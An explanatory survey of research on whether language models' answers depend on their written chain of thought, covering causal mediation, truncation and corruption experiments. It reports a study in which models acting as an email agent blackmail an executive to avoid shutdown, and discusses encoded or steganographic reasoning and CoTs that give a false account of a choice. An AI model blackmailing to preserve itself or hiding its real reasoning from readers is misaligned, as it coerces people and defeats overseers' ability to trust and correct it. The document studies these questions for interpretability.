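# How much of a language model's reasoning depends on its written chain of thought

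## Three parts of a model's computation and what it means for one to depend on the text

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text, one small piece at a time. Given a question, it can answer straight away or first write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). The technique spread in 2022, when several groups showed that models solve more problems when prompted to work step by step. Developers now train models to write long chains of thought without such a prompt. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, reports large gains on mathematics and symbolic logic, but much smaller gains and sometimes losses elsewhere. Models still write equally fluent CoTs on questions where doing so doesn't improve accuracy.

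A chain of thought (CoT) reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it may be one. But the model generated that text and then received it as input, while it could also keep working directly from the question. Did the text cause the answer, or would the model have given the same answer anyway? Reading the text can't settle this, however sensible it looks. Asking the question precisely requires some idea of how the model generates the text.

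### How a transformer writes before it answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically several dozen, each of which revises the numbers at every position in the text. After the last layer, the network converts the activations at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token, so a CoT of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes, and the answer takes a few more.

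Each layer has two components. One processes each position separately, and the other, attention, brings in information only from earlier positions, so the activations at a token never depend on later tokens. Attention reads the activations at those earlier positions rather than the words themselves, and these activations already contain whatever the lower layers have computed. The software stores what attention needs from earlier positions, so the question's activations are still available at every layer when the model reaches its answer, however much text it has written in between.

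This gives two routes from question to answer. On the written route, the question influences which CoT tokens the model samples, and those tokens influence the answer. On the direct route, attention at the answer reads the stored activations of the question, and the CoT tokens need play no part. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the probabilities, which come to this if Q stands for the whole prompt, C for the CoT and A for the answer:

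p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | Q, C)

Each factor is a product with one term per token. The last factor is conditioned on both Q and C. The architecture allows the answer to depend on either, and training determines how much it depends on each.

Models have known mechanisms both for using written steps and for reasoning without them. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention components that attend to an earlier written step to produce the next one, for example reading "Step 4" to write "Step 5". They also describe models that chain facts internally. Early layers identify an intermediate entity that the text never mentions, and later layers use it to finish the inference.

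The two routes are hard to separate in an experiment. Even if an experimenter blocks attention from the answer to the question, unwritten information from the question can still reach the answer through the activations at the CoT positions. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to answer from their written steps, uses this kind of blocking and points out that the CoT positions attended to the question while the model was writing them, so their activations still hold information from it. Those activations may contain a good deal that the readable tokens do not. An experimenter can exclude this extra information by taking the question out of the prompt and recomputing all the activations from the CoT's words alone.

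Still, the hidden computation has limits. Apart from rounding differences, the tokens up to a given position fully determine the activations there, so the model can't accumulate hidden information over a CoT that is independent of the visible text. It can, however, compute things from the question that the CoT never mentions. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as a sampled token, which limits how many sequential steps the model can take without writing out a result.

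### Writing it, using it, and working around it

In September 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that nobody fully understands what a model is doing as it computes an answer. He said this includes three things: creating the chain of thought (CoT), internal reasoning that causally depends on the CoT, and internal reasoning that doesn't. He mentioned the list only in passing, and mainly argued that papers on "unfaithful" reasoning had tested something much narrower than people thought. But the list is a good way to divide up the problem, because the three items call for different experiments.

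The *writing computation* is the internal processing that determines which CoT tokens the model generates. *CoT-dependent processing* is internal processing that would change if someone changed the CoT tokens. *CoT-independent processing* is internal processing that bears on the answer and would stay the same if someone changed the CoT tokens.

When a model multiplies 347 by 28, it might first write that 347 × 20 is 6940 and 347 × 8 is 2776. The processing that produces those digits is writing computation. The model then reads both numbers from its text and adds them. This step is CoT-dependent because changing either written number would change the sum. Some layers may also have estimated directly from the question that the product is slightly under 10,000 and ends in 6. If that estimate makes the model more likely to answer 9716, the processing that produced it is CoT-independent.

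These parts overlap in time. Every CoT token after the first comes from a forward pass that takes earlier CoT as input, so the processing that writes the sum is writing computation and is also CoT-dependent with respect to the two partial products. The three parts are causal roles rather than regions of the network or stages of its work, so a single attention head could contribute to all three within one answer.

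Here, "would stay the same" refers to the information that activations encode and its effect on the answer, not to their exact values. Changing one token changes almost every later activation at least slightly, so if the values had to be identical, hardly anything after the CoT begins would count as independent. The estimate "a bit under 10,000, ending in 6" is CoT-independent if it is still present after the tokens change and still affects the answer in the same way.

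### Causal diagrams and the two senses of "faithful"

Arrows are a convenient shorthand for claims about what causes what. The simplest picture of a reasoning model is a chain:

question → CoT → answer

Here the answer depends on the question only by way of the text. A different picture has the model work the problem out internally and then produce both text and answer from the result:

CoT ← hidden reasoning → answer

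In one case, the question causes hidden reasoning that produces both the chain of thought (CoT) and the answer. The two agree because they share this source, and changing the CoT would not change the answer. In another case, the question affects the answer both through the CoT and directly.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call these the causal chain, the common cause and the full connection. They add a fourth structure, isolation, in which neither the instruction nor the CoT affects the answer. They describe a model in the causal chain as reasoning and a model in the common-cause structure as explaining, because it writes a justification for an answer it already has. They edited instructions and CoTs in 24 pairings of a model with a task and sorted each pairing by which edits had a statistically significant effect. Ten were full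 connection, five were common cause, five were isolation and four were the causal chain. Full connection was unsurprisingly the most common, since left-to-right attention permits all of these arrows and a model can use any subset of them.

Those labels don't correspond directly to the three parts. When Bao and colleagues edited "the instruction", they reworded the task or inserted a false suggestion about the answer, but they didn't change the problem itself. A model that solved the problem silently and ignored the suggestion would therefore be classified as isolation. They acknowledge this, saying that in isolation the answer comes either directly from the question or from chance. So even when their diagrams show no arrow from "instruction", the model may have reached its answer entirely by the direct route.

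"CoT" in such a diagram is also ambiguous, as nostalgebraist noted in a comment under the post. It can mean the literal string of tokens or the considerations that the text brings up. If it means the tokens, arrows can only run from earlier tokens to later ones, so an arrow from the answer back to the CoT is impossible, and the only interesting question is whether the extra arrow from question to answer exists. If it means the considerations, the backward arrow is possible, because the answer may already be fixed in the activations before the model writes the first word of its argument, and the argument may then follow from that answer. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

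The literature uses "faithful" in two senses. In one, a CoT is faithful if the answer is a function of the CoT alone, which is the case the chain diagram depicts. In the other, a CoT is faithful if it describes how the model really reached its answer. Experimenters can test the first by changing the text, but testing the second requires knowing how the model reached its answer, and for most questions nobody does. So researchers often use the first as a proxy for the second. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) says that the metric in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the answer depends on the CoT, as a proxy for how well the CoT matches the internal computation.

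nostalgebraist argued that dependence on the CoT alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for the CoT to be an accurate description. It isn't necessary because the CoT and the answer can have a common cause. If a question is easy, the model may work it out in a single forward pass, then use that hidden result both to write an accurate account of what it did and to give the answer. Replacing the account with nonsense wouldn't change the answer, so the CoT would fail the test for dependence despite being accurate.

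It isn't sufficient because the answer can depend on the text in some way other than through the argument the text appears to make. The post's example is steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking text. The CoT appears to argue for A based on B, while its choice of words conveys a different argument for A, based on C. In a more ordinary case, a model might pick option B because of a hint in the prompt, write an argument that ends in "so the answer is B", and then copy the B from its own last line. This fits the chain diagram, since everything that reached the answer went through the text, but the text still gives a false account of why the model chose B.

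One objection is that the second sense asks too much of any explanation. nostalgebraist observes that people leave out most of what influences their decisions, often because they have no access to it, and nobody expects otherwise. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes a similar argument about models. A transformer spreads its computation over many components at once, so a paragraph of English can only be a lossy compression of it, and some of what researchers have labelled unfaithful may merely be incomplete. The paper adds that a model might follow several lines of reasoning at once and write down only one. These points seem right, but it matters what the text leaves out. If the omitted factor decided the answer, a reader who trusts the CoT will be wrong about what the model would have done without that factor, even if we call the text incomplete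 rather than unfaithful.

### Meaning, wording and length

"The answer depends on the CoT" can itself mean three things.

Depending on the text can mean that the answer depends on what the text says. A careful paraphrase then doesn't change the answer, but a change in content does, such as a different partial product in a multiplication. Most people mean this when they say that a model reasons in words.

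The computation can also depend on the exact wording of the text. In that case, a paraphrase that preserves the meaning for a human reader changes the answer, because it removes information carried by the particular words. A model could in principle run a long calculation this way, using the visible tokens to store information that a reader doesn't see. It would be natural to call such a chain of thought *unfaithful*, even though the computation depends entirely on its tokens.

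Finally, the answer may depend only on how many tokens the CoT contains. Each additional token gives the network another column of activations, and so more computation, before it answers. If that is all the CoT contributes, a row of dots of the same length would work equally well. Lanham and colleagues list this possibility separately from post-hoc reasoning.

The LessWrong post *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* names the cases in which a model's reasoning doesn't depend on the visible meaning of its text. *Encoded reasoning* relies on text that the reader can't decode, or on extra information inside text that looks ordinary. *Hidden parallelized reasoning* takes place in the activations without showing up in the CoT. In an earlier comment on nostalgebraist's post, maxnadeau drew nearly the same distinction and explained why it matters. Additional positions let a model do more computation in parallel,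 whereas a code in the wording lets it reason in steps that build on each other, and so supports much longer hidden trains of thought.

The definition of CoT-independent processing has to account for the CoT's length. A calculation that runs in the columns above the CoT tokens, whatever those tokens are, would survive if the tokens were replaced but not if they were deleted. "Changed" in the definition should therefore mean replaced by the same number of other tokens. The calculation then counts as CoT-independent, even though it needs the columns. This also means that an experiment that simply deletes the CoT can't show whether the model needed the content of the tokens or just the extra columns.

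### Total, direct and indirect effects

The statistical methods for splitting an effect between two routes come from medicine and social science. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Judea Pearl (2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also acts on the disease, so the drug affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin. For a language model, the changed prompt corresponds to the drug and the CoT corresponds to the aspirin. Statisticians call a variable like the aspirin or the CoT a mediator.

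Let f(q, c) be the probability that the model gives to some particular answer when the prompt contains question q and the text contains CoT c. Compare a baseline prompt q₀, for which the model writes c₀, with a changed prompt q₁, for which it writes c₁. Then:

- total effect = f(q₁, c₁) − f(q₀, c₀)
- natural direct effect = f(q₁, c₀) − f(q₀, c₀)
- natural indirect effect = f(q₀, c₁) − f(q₀, c₀)

The total effect is the difference between two ordinary runs. For the direct effect, the experimenter changes the prompt but keeps the CoT the model wrote for the old one. For the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the old prompt and pastes in the CoT the model wrote for the new one. Since sampling gives a different CoT each time, all three are averages in practice. Pearl also defines a *controlled* direct effect, for which the mediator is held at one chosen value k in both runs: f(q₁, k) − f(q₀,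 k).

In medicine, the natural effects are hard to measure because researchers would have to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, and nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. Language models don't have this problem, because an experimenter can run the same network on the same question as often as needed with any text pasted in. But two of the four combinations pair a question with a CoT that the model wrote for a different prompt, and the model's behavior in those cases may be poor evidence of how it behaves with its own text.

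Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, changed the question itself. In one pair of questions, the first is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the second is whether he is similar to the god Neptune. The reasoning for the first focuses on how different the gods are, and the reasoning for the second is that both rule the sea. Giving the model the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning measures the indirect effect, and giving it the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning measures the direct effect. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 percentage points when they swapped the reasoning and by 1 point when they swapped the question. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 21 points when they swapped the reasoning and by 30 when they swapped the question.

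Zaman and Srivastava changed less. Their q₁ is q₀ plus a line stating that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, picked at random from those the model had not chosen without the hint, and f is the probability of that option. They looked at CoTs that never mentioned the professor. Even so, the indirect effect was above zero for all three of the small models they tested in their main experiment, on all three sets of questions, and the direct effect was often about as large. So the hint was travelling along both routes. How it divided between them varied with the kind of hint: one placed in the prompt as metadata acted mostly directly, while one conveyed by black squares next to the suggested option acted mostly through the text. (An automatic judge decided which CoTs mentioned the hint, and it was not very accurate, so a few of the CoTs counted as silent may not have been.)

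In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a teaching programme that raises exam scores directly by β and also leads students to do α more units of homework, each worth γ points. The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is αγ, and the total is β + αγ. The effects no longer add up this way when one route changes the effect of the other. Pearl's earlier paper describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it is the effect of giving the patient the drug without the aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

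What always holds is this:

total effect = natural direct effect + [f(q₁, c₁) − f(q₁, c₀)]

The term in brackets is the drop when the experimenter keeps the question and removes its CoT. It equals the indirect effect in the linear case, but in general one can be 0 while the other is 1.

### When both routes carry the same answer

Suppose a model gets two questions, 347 × 28 and "What language is spoken in Paris?" The table shows the model's probability for the correct answer, 9716 or French, using invented numbers. In the corrupted CoT for the multiplication, someone has changed 2776 to 2876, which makes the sum 9816. The corrupted CoT for Paris comes from nostalgebraist's post and contains the claim that everyone in France speaks Italian.

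| Invented probabilities | Question, own CoT | Question, corrupted CoT | Question, no CoT | Question blanked out, own CoT | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 × 28 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Paris | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The multiplication is the easy case to interpret, and here the model is using the text. Removing the CoT lowers the result from 0.97 to 0.10. Corrupting it lowers the result further, to 0.04, because the wrong digit makes the model more likely to answer 9816.

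For Paris, deleting the CoT lowers the probability of "French" by only 0.01, and corrupting it lowers it by 0.09, yet the model can still use the CoT. When the question is blanked out, the model answers "French" with probability 0.95 from the text alone, so it can read the answer off its CoT almost as well as it can recall it. With "neither" as the baseline, the indirect effect is 0.96 for the multiplication and 0.94 for Paris. The bracketed term, which is the drop from removing the CoT, is 0.87 for the multiplication and 0.01 for Paris. This gap comes from the direct route, whose effect is 0.10 for the multiplication and 0.97 for Paris. For Paris, either route is enough by itself, so removing one has little effect while the other remains.

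If editing the CoT doesn't change the answer, the model may be ignoring its CoT, or it may be reading the CoT and drawing the right conclusion from it while also having the same conclusion available from elsewhere. nostalgebraist points out that interpretability researchers constantly see this inside networks, where they disable one component and a later one makes up for it. They call this self-repair. nostalgebraist also questions whether a model *ought* to follow the corrupted text. Someone who has just heard their own voice say that Parisians speak Italian, and who can then choose the last word freely, would do well to say "French", even though that answer is unfaithful if "faithful" means "a function of the CoT alone".

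Real results follow the same pattern as the invented ones. When Fu, Bao and colleagues inserted random content into parts of GPT-4's CoTs (*Correlation or Causation*, 2025), its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% at multiplication but only from 99.8% to 99.4% at addition. Taken alone, the addition result could mean either of the two things above.

Bao and colleagues ran the reverse test on an older model, GPT-3.5, by replacing its worked solutions with correct ones. This raised accuracy from 45% to 64% on multiplication and from 74% to 100% on the GSM8K problems, but made almost no difference on addition (78% before, 77% after). If the text had been a second route to the answer, sufficient by itself, correct text should have fixed some of the 22% of sums that were wrong. The conclusion that the model made little use of its CoT therefore looks fair for addition. Unedited solutions also support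 this conclusion. When GPT-3.5 wrote faulty working for an addition problem, its answer was still correct more than 60% of the time, and for GPT-4 the figure was 74%.

Fu and colleagues report another null result, but it should be interpreted differently. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of thinking, then a tidier solution, then the answer. When they put random content into the thinking, accuracy at addition fell from 99.6% to 99.4%. When they did the same to the solution, it fell to 27.8%. However, they held the solution fixed while they corrupted the thinking, and the model had written that solution with the original thinking in its context. Their edit therefore measures only the thinking's influence on the answer that doesn't pass through the solution. The thinking may have determined every line of the solution, and so the answer, and this test would still have found almost no effect.

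Some researchers look for the two routes inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports on internal features that matter both when a model reasons in writing and when it predicts an answer directly. Intervening on these features had a similar effect on the answer's probability in both modes, and a much larger effect than intervening on comparison sets of features. The paper takes this to mean that the model can use the same features through reasoning or through direct retrieval. This result is consistent with two routes, but also with both modes starting from one shared reading of the question. Because the paper compares separate runs with and without a CoT, it doesn't show whether the model uses both routes within a single answer.

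## Cutting short and corrupting the written reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning and ask again. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, did this in 2023, and researchers still use and adapt their tests. Their numerical results are dated, because their main model, which had 175 billion parameters, wrote about four sentences before answering, while current reasoning models can write for pages.

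They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from school science to algebra. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought. After each one, they asked the model in a new turn for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then edited the chains of thought and asked again.

The *early answering* test checks for post-hoc reasoning by cutting the CoT off after each sentence in turn, starting with no CoT, and measuring how often the model gives the same answer as with the full text. If the answer was fixed before the model wrote anything, cutting the CoT short should not change it.

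*Adding mistakes* is a harsher test of the same hypothesis. A second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains an error. The experimenters discard everything after that sentence, and the original model continues from the error and then answers. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20%, and the original model then computed 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%, even though the correct option was slightly closer.

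*Paraphrasing* tests whether the exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. A language model reworded the first few sentences of the CoT, and the original model wrote the rest and answered. The paraphrasing model never saw the question, which gave it no reason to slip in reasoning of its own. Here the measure was accuracy, and it stayed close to the original on almost every task. That counts against the idea that this model gained its accuracy from a code in its phrasing. A code that survives paraphrase, such as one in the order of the points, would have escaped the test. (A further test replaced the whole CoT with dots.)

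### The area over the curve

To get one number per task, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched the original against the share of the CoT that the model had seen. If s(x) is the share of matching answers when the model has seen a fraction x of its CoT, the area over the curve (AOC) is the area between s and the 100% line:

AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − s(x)) dx

Suppose a model's answers match its full-CoT answers 40% of the time when it sees none of a three-sentence CoT, 60% with one sentence, 80% with two and 100% with all three. With straight lines between these points, the AOC is 0.30. A model that always gives the same answer, however early the CoT is cut, scores 0. The reported AOC is an average of the AOCs for each CoT length, weighted by how common each length was. For the mistakes test, x is the share of the CoT before the error.

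| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
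| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The CoT changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. Answers can depend on the CoT without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, they depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA, yet the CoT added only one point of accuracy because it turned nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

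On every task, adding a mistake changed more answers than cutting the text did. This makes sense because an error pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, while a cut only removes support. But some of the difference may be chance, because the model samples a new continuation after the error, which can end in a different answer even without an error.

### Larger models, easier questions

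Lanham and colleagues also compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without its chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model kept its answer more often than the 13-billion one. On six tasks, the 13-billion model changed its answer more often than the smaller models did, so a plot of unchanged answers against size is roughly V-shaped. On addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, unchanged answers became more common as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. They concluded that smaller models often reason more faithfully than larger ones.

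Bentham and colleagues repeated the size comparison on three families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They found a similar V-shaped pattern in one family, Pythia DPO, but its lowest point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In Llama 2, unchanged answers became more common with size starting from the smallest model they tested, which had 7 billion parameters.

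Bentham and colleagues also found a fault in the measure. A weak model may give the same letter with and without a CoT because it nearly always picks that letter. They therefore asked each question twice without a CoT, shuffling the options in between, and divided the original score by how often the model picked the same letter both times. The small Pythia models' high scores fell sharply, and most of the left side of the V disappeared. The corrected score rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variance across models and tasks, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected score. They saw this as a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness at all, since a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily become less faithful when the model gets better at a task.

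Part of the link is arithmetic. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly without a CoT and a share *b* correctly with one, then both answers are correct, and so match, on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. On ARC Easy both accuracies were 96%, so at least 92% of answers had to match, regardless of how the model used its text. On AQuA the accuracies were too low to guarantee any agreement. As with the earlier question about the language of Paris, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored its text.

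One remedy is to leave out every question that the model gets right with no CoT. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does this when it runs a version of early answering on reasoning models. Of the remaining questions, it keeps only those where the full CoT raises the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This removes the forced agreement, but the result applies only to questions where the model needed the CoT.

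Human labels link unfaithfulness with wrong answers, whereas the size comparison links it with right ones. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked several such measures against human labels of which CoTs were unfaithful. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful CoT above a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing. No measure of this kind beat the 0.696 scored by using only whether the answer was wrong, because 69% of the CoTs labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. On wrong answers alone, none of the measures did detectably better than guessing. The annotators couldn't see inside the models either, and they were probably judging whether the text made a believable case for the answer, while the measures were picking up whether the answer needed the text.

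### Words the model would not have written

nostalgebraist's example of someone who hears their own voice say that Parisians speak Italian is an objection to the corruption tests in particular. After a false sentence like that, a model that knows the answer can be truthful or consistent, but not both, and it would never have written the sentence by itself. On this view the result for larger models isn't sinister. They know more answers outright, so more of their questions are like the one about Paris. Lanham and colleagues had suggested much the same explanation, and their addition results support it.

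He also objects that edited text is unlike anything the model writes by itself, so the model's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how the model treats its own reasoning.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to early answering, because shortening a CoT adds nothing false to it, though a CoT that breaks off halfway is unusual too. The objection is also weaker when the model can't find the answer without writing. Someone who doesn't know what 347 × 28 is and states a wrong partial product can't choose the true answer over the one consistent with their mistake unless they work it out again.

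Models might also notice the tampering and answer differently because of it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the CoTs and asked four open reasoning models which ones had changed. Even when warned that changes were possible, the models usually did only slightly better than chance, including when the second half of the CoT was missing. Without a warning they were at chance. According to *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), models tend to say yes to such questions, which could hide some real ability. But the models did no better at finding an edit when told that there was one. They located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time, compared with 42.5% to 89.5% for an inserted step unrelated to the problem.

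So models rarely seem to detect edits. That doesn't answer nostalgebraist, because a model can recognize that a sentence is false without identifying who wrote it, and none of these edits was a deliberate factual error.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the complaint about unnatural text. They used a fictional scenario in which models, acting as a company's email agent, sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the CoTs. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other CoTs. They obtained others by running the model repeatedly from the same point until it wrote a sentence with the right meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while the model's own sentences changed it much more, in some cases eliminating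 it. An experimenter who had tried only handwritten sentences would have concluded that the CoT hardly mattered.

The pattern was reversed on math problems. The model carried on as if nothing had happened after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of its own resampled sentences, compared with 24.5% and 11.4% in the blackmail scenario. These figures describe only the next line or so of text, not the answer, but they suggest that models are less likely to ignore text they didn't write in calculations than in decisions. Most corruption experiments use calculations, so the objection is weaker against them than it first looks.

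### Following one changed number

In an arithmetic problem, an experimenter who changes a number can calculate what the new answer should be. Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Google's PaLM Bison. The method treats the CoT as a causal model in which each number in the question or the working is a variable, and each written calculation defines how one variable determines the next.

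In one problem, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single ones. PaLM Bison wrote that 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. Tan changed 120 to 206, deleted the rest and let the model continue. If it was using its written number, it should answer 206 + 67 = 273, and it did. Tan made over 1,300 such changes per model, across 27 problems that all three models had solved with correct working. Some changed numbers in the question, which tests how the model reads the question instead of how it uses its CoT. When Tan changed intermediate numbers in the CoT, PaLM Bison gave exactly the predicted answer 80% of the time, Command 66% and GPT-3.5 60%.

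This is stronger evidence than a count of changed answers. If changing a token changes the answer, and nothing else differs between the runs, some processing must have depended on that token. (Tan also turned off random sampling, so chance can't explain the difference.) But a changed answer might only mean that the model became confused, whereas an answer of 273 is hard to explain unless the model read 206 and added 67 to it. Even so, the result only concerns the processing that *uses* the number, and doesn't show how the model got 120 in the first place, which is part of the writing computation.

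When the edit didn't change the final answer, GPT-3.5 had often ignored the altered number and continued with the right one. At other times it announced a mistake, corrected it and got the original answer. Tan points out that the model can only correct an altered number by reading it and comparing it with a value from somewhere else, so in these cases the processing clearly depended on the CoT. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't establish that the model ignored the edit. It also doesn't establish that the model had the right value ready in its activations, because the model was still writing and could have gone back to the question and worked the step out again.

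### Correct working with a wrong last line

A CoT often ends by stating the answer, and a model that answers afterwards can copy it without using the working above. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how badly this can distort the results of a corruption test. The test used school math problems from GSM8K, and most of the CoTs were the dataset's own worked solutions, which end with "The answer is" and a number.

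When Garcia corrupted the final third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third had no effect. Most of the drop seems to have come from corrupting the sentence that states the answer, because when Garcia removed that sentence and repeated the test, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model still needed the solution as a whole, since it got just 6% right from the question alone, but it could apparently manage without any one third.

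Garcia then varied the working and the last line separately. The same model scored 100% when both were correct and 2% when both were wrong. It scored 95% when only the last line was correct and 40% when only the working was correct. Correct working therefore raised the score, but by much less than a correct last line, which was one short sentence.

Models vary widely in how often they follow a wrong last line. In the larger runs with correct working, Qwen 2.5-3B followed it 63% of the time and Mistral-7B 98%. The wording also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed one version 59% of the time and a more forceful one 100% of the time, if stray minus signs are ignored. Two models with 14 billion parameters followed it 30% and 48% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B, given the milder wording, followed it 1% of the time. This trend suggests the problem fades in large models, though Garcia tested nothing above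 32 billion parameters.

When Garcia changed only the last line of CoTs that Qwen 2.5-3B had written itself, the model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, about as often as before. Distrust of text the model hadn't written therefore doesn't explain these results. The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer placed above the question only 2% of the time.

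Qwen 2.5-3B did seem to reach its answer through the written steps. Garcia also stopped the model after each step of its own CoT and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Once it had written the answer down, it mostly just copied it.

This matters most for experiments that corrupt an early step and leave the original conclusion in place, as Fu and colleagues did when they corrupted DeepSeek-R1's thinking but kept the finished solution. If the answer stays the same, the model may have copied it from that conclusion. Lanham and colleagues' mistakes test avoids this problem because the model writes its own ending after the error. Their early answering test has the problem in part, since the last cut often removes the stated answer, and some of the dependence the test measures could be on that one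 line.

### Errors in easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also made the model continue from an error, on a much larger scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted the steps after it and had the model carry on without a new prompt. For example, they changed a number or confidently asserted a wrong option. They classed the continuation as self-correction if it openly corrected the error and reached the right answer, silent bypass if it reached the right answer without openly correcting the error, and error propagation if it ended in a wrong answer. The table gives the rate of error propagation, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

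| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In Gemma and Llama, errors in the written reasoning lead to a wrong answer more often on the sets that are harder for the model. The three sets also differ in other ways, and GSM8K originally received a different kind of edit, so Jia and Mu ran extra comparisons. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The comparison within MMLU is probably the best evidence that difficulty itself matters, because the format and the edits were the same throughout. The rate there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology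 to 53.7% in global facts.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, is an exception. It rarely followed errors in the written reasoning, even on problems where its accuracy was low. Jia and Mu attribute this to its tendency to check its own work. If they are right, how often a model follows an error depends on its training as well as on the difficulty of the problem.

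Whether a recovery counted as bypass or self-correction depended heavily on the labelling model's instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, bypass made up between 4% and 89% of the relabelled recoveries. The count of wrong answers was steadier, but it was too high on BIG-Bench Hard because the scoring had missed some correct answers. People checked a random sample and found a rate of 24% there instead of 44%, still above 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. Some of the original correct answers on hard questions may also have been lucky, so any disturbance could have made them wrong. But continuations that went wrong reused words from the injected error more often than those that silently recovered, so the error itself caused at least some of the wrong answers.

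Jia and Mu describe the CoT on easy tasks as decorative, but their experiment shows only that the answer didn't depend on the one corrupted step. It could still have depended on the CoT as a whole, since Gemma kept writing after the error and may have recovered by writing out correct steps and using those.

Tan's results on the same set of school problems are very different from the 3.9%. In a very similar procedure, Tan's models carried an altered intermediate number through to the answer 60% to 80% of the time. The edits were different and the models were older, and either could explain the gap. Language models don't seem to rely on their written arithmetic at a fixed rate, even for one kind of problem.

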